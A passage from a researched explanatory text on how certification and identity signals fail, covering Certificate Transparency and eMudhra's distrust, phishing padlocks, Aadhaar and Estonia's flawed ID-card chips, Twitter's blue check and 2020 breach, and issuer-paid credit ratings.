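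Google was not satisfied with the answers. The Chrome Root Program, which manages Chrome's list of authorities, wrote in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight known keys. Chrome would therefore reject certificates under eMudhra's remaining root if they were first logged after 16 November 2026, but older ones would keep working. An authority can write any date into a certificate, but it can't backdate the promise from an independent log. The logs thus let a browser maker phase out an issuer without breaking all its customers' sites at once, which nobody could safely do with DigiNotar.

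Some disruption followed anyway. eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing. By 10 November, users had reported that two Indian government websites would not load, and Mozilla's public case file on the failure, *eMudhra* (2026), was still open.

### The padlock and phishing

Logs don't stop users from reading too much into a certificate, such as taking the padlock as a sign that a site is honest. A fraudster who registers a domain name that looks like a bank's does control that name, so a certificate confirming his control is accurate.

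PhishLabs, a company that tracks phishing, found a padlock on 25% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017 and on 49% a year later. In its figures for the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, the share using secure connections reached 74% in the last quarter of 2019 and 84% in the last quarter of 2020. Honest sites were moving to secure connections in the same years, helped by free certificates, so the padlock no longer helped to tell an honest site from a fraudulent one. In 2018 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure", and phishers may have wanted to avoid that label more than they wanted the padlock.

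Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, a certificate reseller, searched the public logs in 2017 and found 15,270 Let's Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the name. He checked a sample of 1,000 and judged that almost 97% were for phishing. His employer sold certificates that competed with Let's Encrypt's free ones, but anyone could repeat the search.

Let's Encrypt had argued in 2015 that certificate authorities are poorly positioned to police fraud. They see the domain name but not the page, which the owner can change the day after getting the certificate, and browsers already block known phishing sites by other means. Refusing names that contain "PayPal" would stop the least careful fraudsters, but it would also suggest to users that the authority had vetted the sites it approved. In September 2023, Google instead replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral icon of two sliders, treating a secure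 connection as normal, and kept the warning for unencrypted pages.

### Do the logs only move trust elsewhere?

A sceptic could argue that Certificate Transparency only moves trust from about a hundred certificate authorities to a few log operators and browser makers.

The argument is weak for log operators, because they have little room to cheat unseen. An operator could sign a promise and never add the entry, or show one tree to browsers and a different one to domain owners. Either trick leaves signed evidence: a promise with no entry behind it, or two roots that cannot belong to the same log. Somebody has to check for that evidence, and Chrome checks a sample of the promises its users receive. Browsers also require promises from separate operators, so an attacker would need one corrupt certificate authority and two corrupt logs to stay hidden. In 2020 an intruder used a flaw in server-management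 software to get access to the signing key of a log run by DigiCert, a certificate company. DigiCert retired the log, and the key alone would not have been enough to make Chrome accept a false certificate.

The operators are not fully independent of the issuers, however. DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and Google all run both logs and certificate authorities. Google also makes the most widely used browser and owns many of the sites that attackers most want to impersonate.

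The objection is stronger against browser makers. They decide which authorities and logs to trust and which certificates to block, and a hash tree doesn't constrain those choices. They already had this power in 2011, when Mozilla and Microsoft decided how quickly DigiNotar's Dutch customers would lose their connections. There are some checks on it, since Mozilla and Google publish their lists of authorities, which lets outsiders see additions and removals, and each browser maker decides for itself. But if one of them left a bad authority on its list under government pressure, the logs could show the false certificates but would not stop its browser from accepting them.

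Domain owners also have to watch the logs, and some have far more resources for this than others. Google has staff who can search for its name under every country-code domain and block a certificate in its own browser within hours. It contacted the other victims of the September hijacks where it could, but warned that it might not have found every affected domain. A small business in Ghana that never searched the logs might still not know that someone else had held a valid certificate for its site.

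## National identity systems: Aadhaar and Estonia's ID card

Like a browser, a bank or a benefits office has to deal with strangers. India and Estonia have each built a central identity system that nearly the whole population uses.

An *identifier*, such as a name or an account number, shows which person is meant. People prove who they are with an *authenticator*, such as a password, a fingerprint or a secret key on a chip. An identifier can be public, and in practice must be, because everyone who deals with the person needs it. An authenticator protects its owner only as long as nobody else can produce it.

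In the United States, the Social Security number came to be used both to identify people and to verify that they are who they claim to be. The government introduced it in 1936 to track workers' earnings. Employers, banks and hospitals then used it to tell people of the same name apart, so it ended up in many files. Many of these organisations also treated knowledge of the number as proof of identity, so anyone who had seen it in a file could try to borrow money in its owner's name. In 2017 intruders stole about 145 million of these numbers from the credit bureau Equifax. Most victims had to keep theirs, because the government assigns a new number only in exceptional cases.

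### How Aadhaar works

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government agency set up in 2009, gives to residents. Applicants bring documents to an enrolment centre, where an operator photographs them and scans their ten fingerprints and both irises. UIDAI compares these with the records of everyone already enrolled and issues a number if it finds no match. The comparison is meant to catch people who enrol twice, but it can't show whether the name on the documents is real.

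Authentication then works like this:

1. The person gives a bank, say, the number and touches a fingerprint scanner, looks into a camera or types in a code that UIDAI has texted to the registered phone.
2. The bank sends the number and the proof to UIDAI through a licensed intermediary.
3. UIDAI compares the proof with the record under that number and answers yes or no.
4. If the bank asks for a fuller check, called e-KYC ("know your customer"), UIDAI also returns the person's name, address and photograph, so the bank can open an account without paper.

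Between 2017 and 2026, Aadhaar enrolment grew by about a fifth, while the total number of authentication requests grew more than fortyfold. In March 2017 UIDAI had data on 1.11 billion residents and had answered just over 4 billion requests, according to a statement reported by Business Standard (2017). By 2026 Aadhaar had about 1.34 billion living holders, according to the Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). UIDAI's *Authentication Dashboard* (2026) put the total number of requests at 177.6 billion in May 2026. In September 2026 UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, said that it was handling about 100 million requests a day and preparing for 250 to 300 million, as reported in IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

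Much of this growth came from government decisions. More than 3,100 benefit schemes now use Aadhaar. The government also told banks and phone companies to link existing accounts and SIM cards to it. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar requirement for benefits and income tax but struck it down for bank accounts and SIM cards. A 2019 law let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agrees, and Aadhaar remains a quick way to open an account.

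### Logins for sale

In January 2018 Rachna Khaira, a reporter for the Indian newspaper The Tribune, paid 500 rupees (about $8) to an anonymous seller on WhatsApp. Within minutes she received a login that let her enter any Aadhaar number and see the holder's name, address, photograph, phone number and email address. For another 300 rupees she got software that could print an Aadhaar card for anyone whose number she entered. The newspaper suspected that more than 100,000 operators of village service centres had bought similar access. The government had once employed these centres to enrol people in Aadhaar but had later taken the work away.

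A regional UIDAI official told Khaira that in Punjab only he and his superior should have had such a login, and called anyone else's access a major national security breach. On the day the article appeared, UIDAI (2018) denied any breach and called the article misreporting. It said somebody seemed to have misused a search tool meant for officials who handle complaints. UIDAI explained in Business Standard's *Aadhaar data fully safe, no breach possible* that the tool gave no access to biometrics. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Khaira had not reported stolen fingerprints and UIDAI did not deny that an outsider had used the tool.

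UIDAI also said that it kept a complete log of searches and could trace any misuse, but by the newspaper's account the trade had gone on for about six months before a reporter exposed it. Unlike a certificate log, UIDAI's log was closed to outsiders, so they could not look for suspicious searches themselves. Reporting the problem was also risky. The authorities filed a criminal complaint against the newspaper and Khaira the next day, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Police file complaint against journalist and newspaper following data breach exposé* (2018). The responsible minister told Parliament that the police case was against unknown persons (Udayavani's *Aadhaar data safe, not being sold*). By 2026 UIDAI had started a bug bounty programme, which invites researchers to report security flaws.

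Names and Aadhaar numbers are identifiers, so the leak should not have let anyone pass an authentication check. But many people accept a printed Aadhaar card as proof without checking with UIDAI, and a forger with the right details can print a convincing one. Khaira mentioned a man arrested the month before for using a fake card to take money from someone else's bank account.

UIDAI has since made the number and the card harder to misuse. Within a week of the article, it announced a temporary 16-digit number that holders can give out instead of their Aadhaar number and replace whenever they like. Genuine cards also carry a code with UIDAI's digital signature, which a verifier can check without contacting the central database. By November 2026, 300 organisations had signed up for offline checks of this kind, according to Bilkul Online's *UIDAI onboards 300 OVSEs strengthening Aadhaar offline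 verification* (2026). That is very few, given how routinely the country's hotels, landlords and employers ask for the card.

### False enrolments and altered records

India's national auditor found that by November 2019 UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 Aadhaar numbers as duplicates, about 0.04% of those issued. Some of these duplicates were probably honest mistakes. The figure leaves out anyone who enrolled only once but under a false name, because they would have no second record to match.

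Altering a real person's record can be more useful to a thief than creating a false one, because real people have credit histories. In July 2026 Delhi police arrested a man over loans worth 16 million rupees taken out in the names of about 50 people. The police allege that his group first changed the mobile numbers linked to the victims' Aadhaar records (The Pioneer, *Man held in Rs 1.6 crore loan fraud racket*, 2026). One victim learned of his loan only when a debt collector called. Whoever controls the linked number receives UIDAI's one-time codes, so the rules for changing it matter as much as the rules for enrolment. Holders can now change the number in UIDAI's app without visiting a centre.

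Fraudsters can also trick people into giving their real fingerprints. In October 2026 police arrested two men who had allegedly run fake health camps to collect villagers' Aadhaar details and biometrics. They are accused of using these to activate more than 3,000 electronic SIM cards, which the police linked to frauds worth 26.4 million rupees (Rediff's *Fake Health Camps Used For Aadhaar-eSIM Cyber Fraud* (2026)). Even when the right person's finger is on the scanner, a match does not establish that he knows he is registering a phone.

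### Copied fingerprints

The Aadhaar-enabled Payment System lets people withdraw cash from a local agent who uses a small device similar to a card reader. It brought banking to villages without bank branches. Gujarat Police's *Aadhaar AePS Fraud* warns that a customer needs only an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint, with no card, PIN or one-time code.

That leaves the fingerprint as the only authenticator, and fingerprints are not secret. The Tribune's *Online fraud cases with cloned fingerprints on rise* describes criminals copying them from documents on government websites. Property deeds, for example, may carry the parties' thumbprints, and a criminal can make a mould from a clear image. India's central bank told the government that fraud in this system most often happens after a victim's Aadhaar number and fingerprints are compromised, according to a reply to the upper house of Parliament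 (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

Official figures on the scale of the fraud are hard to reconcile. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (2024), the government told Parliament that citizens had so far reported around 29,000 incidents of fraud in the Aadhaar-enabled payment system, though it had no separate count of copied fingerprints. But according to Scroll's *11% of cyber financial frauds done through Aadhaar-enabled payment in 2023*, the ministry's own cybercrime centre had found that the system accounted for 11% of financial cyber fraud in 2023, a year with 1.31 million complaints. If the 11% refers to complaints, that would be about 144,000 cases in one year, but it may instead refer to a sample or to the money lost.

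Either figure is small compared with the number of transactions. The government counted more than 200 million in April 2023. At that rate, 144,000 frauds a year would be about one in 17,000 transactions. The true rate could be higher, because a villager who rarely checks his balance may not notice a withdrawal, let alone report it online.

The payment operator responded by capping cash withdrawals at 50,000 rupees a month, which limits how much a thief can take from each victim. It also advised banks to let customers switch the service off, which reduces the number of possible victims. Agents must prove their own identity by fingerprint for each transaction. UIDAI lets holders lock their biometrics, and in 2023 it introduced software meant to tell a live finger from a copy.

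The system is still heavily used. The Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Indicators* lists about 90 million Aadhaar cash withdrawals in April 2026, more than a fifth of the number at ordinary cash machines. In a 2026 reply to Parliament reprinted by TaxGuru, the government said digital payment fraud of all kinds had increased as digital payments grew. The increase alone doesn't show whether individual payments became riskier.

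UIDAI is also moving towards face authentication. Face checks rose from 120 million in November 2024 to 283 million in November 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Photographs of faces are even easier to find than fingerprints, so these checks are secure only if the software can tell a live person from a picture or video. UIDAI's ten-year plan includes AI-based fraud detection (Business Standard, *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day*, 2026).

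### Estonia's flawed chips

Estonia's ID card uses private keys instead of fingerprints. The keys are stored on the card's chip, and the owner unlocks them with PINs to log in to services or sign documents. The matching public keys are in certificates, just as a website's public key is. By 2017 the cards gave access to about 5,000 public and private services, many of which no longer had a workable paper alternative.

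On 30 August 2017 researchers warned Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) that outsiders could calculate the private keys of many cards from the public ones. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, traced the flaw to software by the chip's manufacturer, Infineon. In the widely used RSA method, the public key contains the product N of two secret prime numbers:

N = p × q

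Both primes should be random, so that nobody can recover them from N. To save time, Infineon's software built each prime by a formula:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a known number, the product of the first few dozen or few hundred primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a vary. In a 512-bit key, the shortest the researchers discuss, each prime should have had 256 random bits but had only 99. An existing method can recover a prime once about half its bits are known. The researchers found a smaller substitute for M that still fixed enough bits for this method to work but left far fewer values of a to try.

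The formula also leaves a pattern in the public key that a laptop can detect in microseconds, so an attacker could pick out the weak keys and spend computing time only on those.

Breaking a flawed 2048-bit key would take one processor core 50 years on average and 100 at most. A thousand cores could do it in about 18 days on average. The cryptographers Bernstein and Lange thought that graphics cards might cut the average energy cost to $2,000 per key (Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017)). At that price, an intelligence service could easily have afforded to break a minister's card, though breaking every affected Estonian card would have cost about $1.5 billion.

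The flawed code dated from 2012 or earlier, yet the chips had passed two respected security certifications. Nemec and colleagues note that Infineon supplied the software without its source code, even for certification. The researchers didn't have the source code either, and found the flaw through statistical oddities in the keys the chips produced.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2017 | RIA announces a possible flaw in almost 750,000 cards and restricts access to the public-key directory |
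| 25 October | A software update for the cards is ready |
| 31 October | Mass renewal begins, with technical problems |
| 3 November | The police and border guard suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards |
| 31 March 2018 | Renewal ends, with 494,000 cards updated |
| 1 April 2018 | The certificates of almost 300,000 remaining cards are revoked |

RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives the final figures. The updated and revoked cards add up to more than 760,000, presumably because some people renewed before the suspension. Most of the revoked cards had not been used online for a year.

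Cardholders could renew at home with a card reader. A few days before the deadline, 339,000 of the 471,000 renewals had been remote (RIA's *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018)). The update switched the cards to elliptic-curve cryptography, which the chips already supported. Without this built-in alternative, Estonia would have suffered much more, according to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that old signatures remained valid because their time stamps showed they were made before the flaw was public.

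RIA knew of no misuse of the flaw. The cost of calculating each key makes mass abuse unlikely, but a signature made with a calculated key looks identical to a genuine one, so a few targeted attacks could have gone unnoticed. The cards also stayed in use for nine weeks after the warning. Valtna-Dvořák (2020), in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*, explains that the government did not revoke them at once because this would have disrupted health services, tax, payments and the government's own exchange of documents.

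Estonia's public certificate directory helped researchers as well as potential attackers. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) used certificates from the directory to show that the card manufacturer had broken the rules by generating some private keys outside the chip. In several cases, different people's cards contained the same key, so the cardholders could impersonate each other. More than 70,000 cards had keys generated outside the chip, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*; the manufacturer denied wrongdoing. As with eMudhra's weak keys, an outsider could find the fault because the certificates were public.

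### Why a key can be replaced and a fingerprint cannot

A key is only a number, so it can be replaced if it leaks. The issuer revokes its certificate, has the chip generate a new key and certifies that one.

If UIDAI blocked a copied fingerprint, it would lock out the owner as well as the thief, because the copy matches the real finger. The owner could switch to another finger, but he has only ten, and UIDAI recorded them all at enrolment. A new Aadhaar number would help only until the thief learned it and could use the copy again.

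The issuer can still require a code or PIN along with the fingerprint, or use scanners that are better at detecting fakes. Because Aadhaar has agents in villages across India, this means replacing or updating a great many devices. One advantage of fingerprints over Estonia's keys is that people don't need a card or a reader and don't have to remember PINs.

### When the system refuses the right person

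Authentication can also fail for a genuine user. The Press Information Bureau lists poor connections, faulty devices, wrong codes and mismatched biometrics as causes. Worn fingertips are a common problem for manual labourers and old people. If 1% of requests failed (a hypothetical rate), there would be a million failures a day at the current volume, although many people would succeed on a second try.

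When a bank pays the wrong person, the bank or the customer loses money, depending on the rules. Scroll reported in 2023 that customers often bore the loss. India's central bank revised its directions on unauthorised electronic transactions in June 2026, according to another parliamentary reply on TaxGuru. Someone wrongly turned away by a ration shop loses the food, but the shop loses nothing, so it has little reason to try again or look for another form of proof.

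Indian law forbids officials to deny benefits to an eligible person because authentication failed, and requires them to accept other proof. UIDAI can't easily check whether staff at the counter follow this rule, because it deliberately keeps no record of what each request was for. This protects people's privacy, but UIDAI's data therefore don't show whether someone was refused a meal or a SIM card.

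### The comparison with paper

Supporters of these systems point out that paper documents were often worse. A poor migrant might have had no document that a bank in another state would accept, and a corrupt official could collect benefits for people who did not exist. Mishra argues that Aadhaar lets people establish trust at a distance and very cheaply. UIDAI claimed in 2017 that Aadhaar-based transfers had saved the government 495 billion rupees in two and a half years. Such savings are hard to interpret, because removing a real person from the rolls saves as much money as removing an invented one.

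Two large experiments by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar give better evidence. Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric smartcards, separate from Aadhaar, to pay pensions and public-works wages. The researchers randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts got them. Wages arrived faster and less money went missing, with no loss of access for the poor. The rollout was incomplete, and officials still paid people who had no card.

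The same researchers studied a requirement in Jharkhand that people authenticate through Aadhaar before collecting subsidised food. The requirement alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number with the scheme received 10% less in benefits. The state later used the electronic records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Theft then fell sharply, but genuine recipients also got less food.

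## The blue check on Twitter and X

Twitter kept no register of its users, and anyone could open an account in anyone else's name. In an example adapted from *Renting credibility*, an article by the European consumer group BEUC, a fan looking for a favourite actor might find ten accounts claiming to be him. Twitter began marking some genuine accounts with a blue check in 2009 because it had decided that taking down impostors was not enough.

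To get the old blue check, account holders had to prove their identity, for instance with a photo of a driving licence, and be notable. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that for many kinds of user, notable meant being in the top 0.05% of accounts in the region by followers or mentions. In the paper's random sample of 173 accounts with the old check, 36% belonged to journalists and 8% to government bodies.

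The check meant that the account belonged to the person or organisation it named. It did not mean that the posts were true.

### How the check came to look like approval

Because Twitter gave the check only to notable people, users also took it as a mark of importance. In 2017 critics attacked Twitter for verifying racists and other extremists, though nobody doubted their identities. Twitter admitted that users saw the check as "an endorsement or an indicator of importance" (quoted in Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, 2019). Twitter stopped taking applications for verification and began enforcing a code of conduct for verified accounts.

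Vaidya and colleagues suspected that this would make the confusion worse. If an account can lose its check for bad behaviour, readers have some reason to think Twitter approves of the accounts that keep it. *What sets Verified Users apart* (2019) reports that other users accused Twitter of favouring liberals in awarding checks, and that right-leaning users in India made similar complaints before the 2019 election.

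### The break-in of July 2020

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates several of the cryptocurrency firms affected by the attack, investigated it and published a report that October. On the afternoon of 14 July, the attackers phoned Twitter employees, posing as the company's IT staff. Some employees reported the calls, but four gave away their login details, according to Cooley (2020) in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*. The first victim did not have access to the account management tools, so the attackers used that login to find employees who did, and called them the next day.

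SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack* summarises the department's findings on the following hours. The attackers first took over accounts with short, coveted usernames, which they discussed selling. They then took over verified accounts, starting with cryptocurrency firms such as Binance and Coinbase and going on to Apple, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Joe Biden. From these accounts they promised to double any bitcoin people sent them. The department thought the attackers had probably picked verified accounts to make the offer look legitimate. The whole attack took about 24 hours.

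The attackers targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of up to 36 and downloaded the data of seven, according to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020). They received about $118,000. Security Affairs (2020) reported that Coinbase stopped more than 1,100 of its customers from sending them about $280,000 more, which is over twice what they received.

This was a compromise because the attackers took over the issuer's internal tools, but they didn't need to issue any checks because the accounts they used already had them. The check on Biden's account still correctly showed whose account it was, but it could not show who was writing the posts. Xiao and colleagues point out that verification was never meant to protect against hijacked accounts. The check's contribution is also hard to measure. These accounts had famous names, long histories and millions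 of followers, so Biden's would probably have fooled nearly as many people without a check.

The posts reached millions of people, so the thieves made at most a few cents per person. Someone trying to disrupt an election could have done far more harm with the same access, and the department published its report weeks before a presidential vote. The department found that Twitter had no chief information security officer at the time, and it proposed a regulator for the largest social media companies, modelled on the supervision of big banks. Twitter restricted its employees' access to the tools. The alleged ringleader, who was 17 at the time of the attack, agreed to serve three years in prison (Krebs on Security, 2023). A British accomplice got five years for this and other crimes (IRS, *U.K. citizen sentenced to five years for cybercrime offenses*, 2023).

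### The check goes on sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 9 November the company began selling the blue check to anyone for $8 a month and stopped asking for proof of identity. Musk called the old arrangement a "lords & peasants system" and argued that a fee would keep out automated accounts.

The argument about bots is partly right. At $8 each, checks for 100,000 fake accounts would cost $800,000 a month, which many spammers could not afford. But an impostor needs only one account, and $8 is a trivial expense for someone who hopes to pass for a large company.

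Impostors appeared almost at once. One bought a check for an account named @EliLillyandCo, after the drug maker Eli Lilly, and announced that insulin was now free. Patients and doctors reacted with hope and confusion. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account, and Xiao and colleagues report that Eli Lilly's market value fell by billions of dollars before then on unusually heavy trading.

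Nobody has established that the false post caused the fall in Eli Lilly's shares, though many people have asserted it. Xiao and colleagues say that the link between the post, the shares and the wider health-care market is hard to determine. A proper test would compare Eli Lilly's share price, minute by minute, with those of other drug makers. Even if the post did move the price, traders may not have believed it. It partly satirized the cost of insulin, and they may have worried about renewed anger over prices.

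Twitter stopped selling the check on 11 November and resumed on 12 December, this time requiring buyers to have a confirmed phone number and an account that was not brand new. A Washington Post journalist still got a check for a fake account of Senator Ed Markey, using an existing account and a temporary phone number. Twitter also introduced a gold check for companies and a grey one for governments.

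The main change in this episode was that Twitter lowered its own standard for the check and kept the same symbol, which none of the four routes of attack quite describes. Some impostors did break Twitter's rules to get their checks, which makes those cases of false issuance, but Twitter hardly tried to stop them. For months, the old checks and the bought ones looked identical in a post, and a reader had to open the account's profile and click on the check to tell them apart. Buyers therefore benefited from the reputation the check had earned when Twitter still examined identity documents.

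### Who bought it, and what readers thought it meant

Xiao and colleagues measured the change in a sample of 2.85 million accounts that had posted in English in October 2022. By 10 January 2023, within a month of the relaunch, about 23,300 of them had bought a blue check and roughly 20,000 still had the old one, so a blue check in this sample was more likely to come from a subscription than from an identity check.

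The researchers also read the posts of 157 accounts that had bought a check. These accounts promoted cryptocurrency projects significantly more often than ordinary accounts or those with the old check. That suggests some promoters wanted to look more legitimate than they were, though they may have wanted the subscription's other features. Fewer than 1% of the buyers were journalists.

In the same month, the researchers asked 299 American adults what Twitter required for a blue check. About 57% knew that it required payment, but 52% wrongly believed that Twitter confirmed the holder's identity. The new colours did not help much, as 80% said they did not know what the gold check meant and 87% said the same about the grey one.

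Public understanding seems to have improved later. In 2023, Powers, Gravel and colleagues asked Americans to explain in their own words how verification worked (*I can say I'm John Travolta…but I'm not John Travolta*, 2024). Of those asked about Twitter, 25% said that it confirmed identity. Part of the drop may come from using an open question, because people tick more items on a list than they think of by themselves.

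### Do badges change what people believe?

The misunderstanding matters only if people act on the check. Vaidya and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 748 people in 2017 and 2,041 in 2018. Each participant saw one made-up tweet from an invented account, such as a restaurant review by "The Food Critic". Some tweets had a blue check, some had the words "Verified account", and some had neither. The researchers then asked whether the participant would be more or less likely to do something related to the tweet, such as eat at the restaurant.

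The check made almost no difference. In the larger experiment, 53.1% of those who saw it found the tweet credible by this measure, compared with 51.2% of those who saw no mark, a gap that chance could easily produce. The experiment had roughly a 78% chance of detecting even a small effect. Only 57% of participants correctly recalled whether their tweet had carried a mark, and 5.9% thought verified accounts were more trustworthy sources.

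These results are evidence against a simple version of the pattern, in which people trust whatever carries the signal. If readers barely react to the check, an attacker gains little by obtaining one. The results also differ from those of the padlock survey, in which many more shoppers said they would continue with an order when they saw the icon.

But nobody had heard of The Food Critic, so the account wasn't impersonating anyone. The false Eli Lilly account used a familiar name, and the check seemed to confirm that the account was genuine. Vaidya and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could be larger for familiar names, which they did not test.

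Powers and colleagues showed 1,600 Americans two contradictory posts, only one of which came from a verified account. In one version, two accounts claimed to be the police department of the same invented town, and one reported a bomb threat while the other denied it. Across all versions, 43.9% of participants thought the verified account was more likely to be right, 24.1% favoured the unverified one, and the rest thought either could be right. The researchers assigned the check at random, so the two accounts should have drawn about equal support if the check had no influence. Yet more than half of the participants said it had not affected their choice.

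The check had about the same effect whether the posts looked like Twitter's or Facebook's, even though Facebook still examined identity documents and Twitter did not. Participants apparently reacted to the symbol without considering what each company had verified. Later in the survey, the researchers described a set of rules for verification and asked again. When the rules required a government ID, 78% favoured the verified account, compared with 72% when they required only a phone number or email address. By then the questions had drawn everyone's attention to the check, which probably raised both figures. Powers and colleagues warn that an impostor could gain trust in the same way by pointing to his own check.

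Other studies also give mixed results. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in *User ID verification* (2025) that a check made little difference for general content but made people more likely to follow accounts that posted about politics. Fewer than half of the participants noticed the check. *Virtual lab coats* describes two experiments with badges that confirmed a person's job or employer. Once participants had read an explanation of the badges, they found people with a confirmed job more credible, even when the job was unrelated to the post's subject. Li, Huusko and colleagues (2025) had people rate tweets through a browser plug-in for a week and found that verification strongly influenced how credible the tweets seemed.

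Together, the experiments suggest that people mostly ignore the check while scrolling, but use it when they have to choose between rival accounts or when something draws their attention to it. The check is therefore more useful to someone impersonating a known company during an emergency than to an unknown account spreading a rumour.

### The European Commission's decision

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Besides the blue check, the fine covers a poor public archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers access to data, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The investigation had begun in December 2023.

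The European Commission found that X deceived users and exposed them to scams and impersonation by selling a "verified" status without meaningfully checking who was behind the account. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a summary by the Polish telecoms regulator UKE, explains that the law does not require platforms to verify anyone. X could have lawfully sold a subscription badge that did not suggest X had confirmed the holder's identity.

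This reasoning depends on what people think X has checked, not on whether they believe what verified accounts post. The surveys give the Commission some support on this point, although they covered Americans and date from 2023. Scammers need only the people who still misunderstand the check, and even if, as X could point out, only a quarter of respondents by then said that Twitter confirmed identity, a quarter is a great many people on a platform of X's size.

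X announced on 20 February 2026 that it had appealed its €120 million DSA fine to the EU's General Court (Brussels Signal, *Musk’s X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court*, 2026). In March it nevertheless proposed changes to the check in Europe, and the Commission said it would assess them (Bloomberg, *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says*, 2026). The US Justice Department announced on 24 September that it had applied to support X in court, and the Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

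### Who should issue the badge?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also began selling badges to anyone in February 2023, but it still required a government ID. An impostor there has to get past the ID check as well as pay. In Powers and colleagues' survey, payment made no measurable difference to which post people believed, but only 43% found a paid system acceptable, compared with 64% for a free one.

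Many people share a name with a celebrity and have genuine documents to prove it. If a badge requires an ID check but has no notability rule, it confirms the holder's name, but not that he is the actor a fan is looking for.

In April 2025 Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, began giving blue checks to some notable accounts and let selected organisations, such as The New York Times, give checks to others. A newspaper knows who its reporters are better than a social network does. Readers can tap a check to see who issued it. Organisations can also use their own web domain as a username, which shows that they control the domain even if they have no badge.

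Each additional organisation that can issue checks is another possible target. An attacker who hijacked a newspaper's Bluesky account could try to give checks to impostors, and readers who didn't tap on the checks would see nothing unusual. Bluesky said its moderators would review each check an outside organisation issued. If they do this carefully, the attacker has to deceive them too.

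## Auditors paid by those they audit: credit ratings and the Gujarat experiment

Twitter chose to lower the standard behind its badge, but a certifier can also lower its standards because its customers want it to. If a company chooses and pays the auditor that certifies it, a strict auditor may lose the work to a lenient one. Customers can capture a certifier this way without a break-in, and often without an explicit bribe.

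Auditors are very commonly paid by those they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists financial accounts, food safety, timber and carbon offsets among the things audited this way. Credit ratings show how much damage the arrangement can do, and an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy.

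### How ratings became compulsory

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The best-known scale runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB. From the 1930s, US regulators made many investors follow these ratings rather than treat them as advice. White (2009), an economist, told the Senate that more than 70 years of financial regulation had put the three big agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, at the centre of the bond market. Banks could not hold bonds that the agencies considered speculative. State regulators imposed a similar rule on insurance companies, and federal regulators later extended it to pension funds. Competition Policy International recounts that in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did the same for brokers and created an official category of recognised agencies, in which it immediately included the big three.

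In 1999, the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that rating agencies sell a "regulatory license", which is access to buyers whom the law would otherwise bar. In his view, a rating can therefore be worth paying for even if it contains no new information.

In Spence's terms, the rules raised the reward for meeting the threshold without making it harder to meet. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that legal requirements to hold highly rated assets pressured the agencies to inflate their ratings. This supports the idea that relying on a signal can weaken it.

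### How sellers shopped for ratings

Before the 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscription. By 2005 the agencies got roughly 90% of their revenue from the sellers of bonds, according to a passage by Partnoy quoted in the blog post *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*. The industry calls this "issuer pays", after the issuer of the bond. In the terms used here, the agency is the issuer and the bond is the subject. One advantage is that everyone can see the ratings for free. Jerome Fons, a former Moody's executive, blamed issuer pays for much of the financial crisis but still opposed a return to subscriptions, because investors could use ratings that others had paid for.

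The pressure was greatest for mortgage securities. A bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold slices of the income. The lowest slice absorbed the first losses, which protected the slices above it. The agency estimated how large this cushion had to be for the top slice to deserve an AAA rating.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a pool is worth $100 million and that three honest agencies would require cushions of $15 million, $20 million and $25 million. AAA slices fetch the best price, so the bank wants the smallest cushion. It hires the first agency if it needs one rating, but if it needs two, as was usual for mortgage securities, it hires the first and second and must provide a $20 million cushion. The third agency earns nothing, even if its estimate is the best of the three, and can win business only by requiring a smaller cushion. Shopping for ratings therefore favours lenient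 ones even if everyone is honest.

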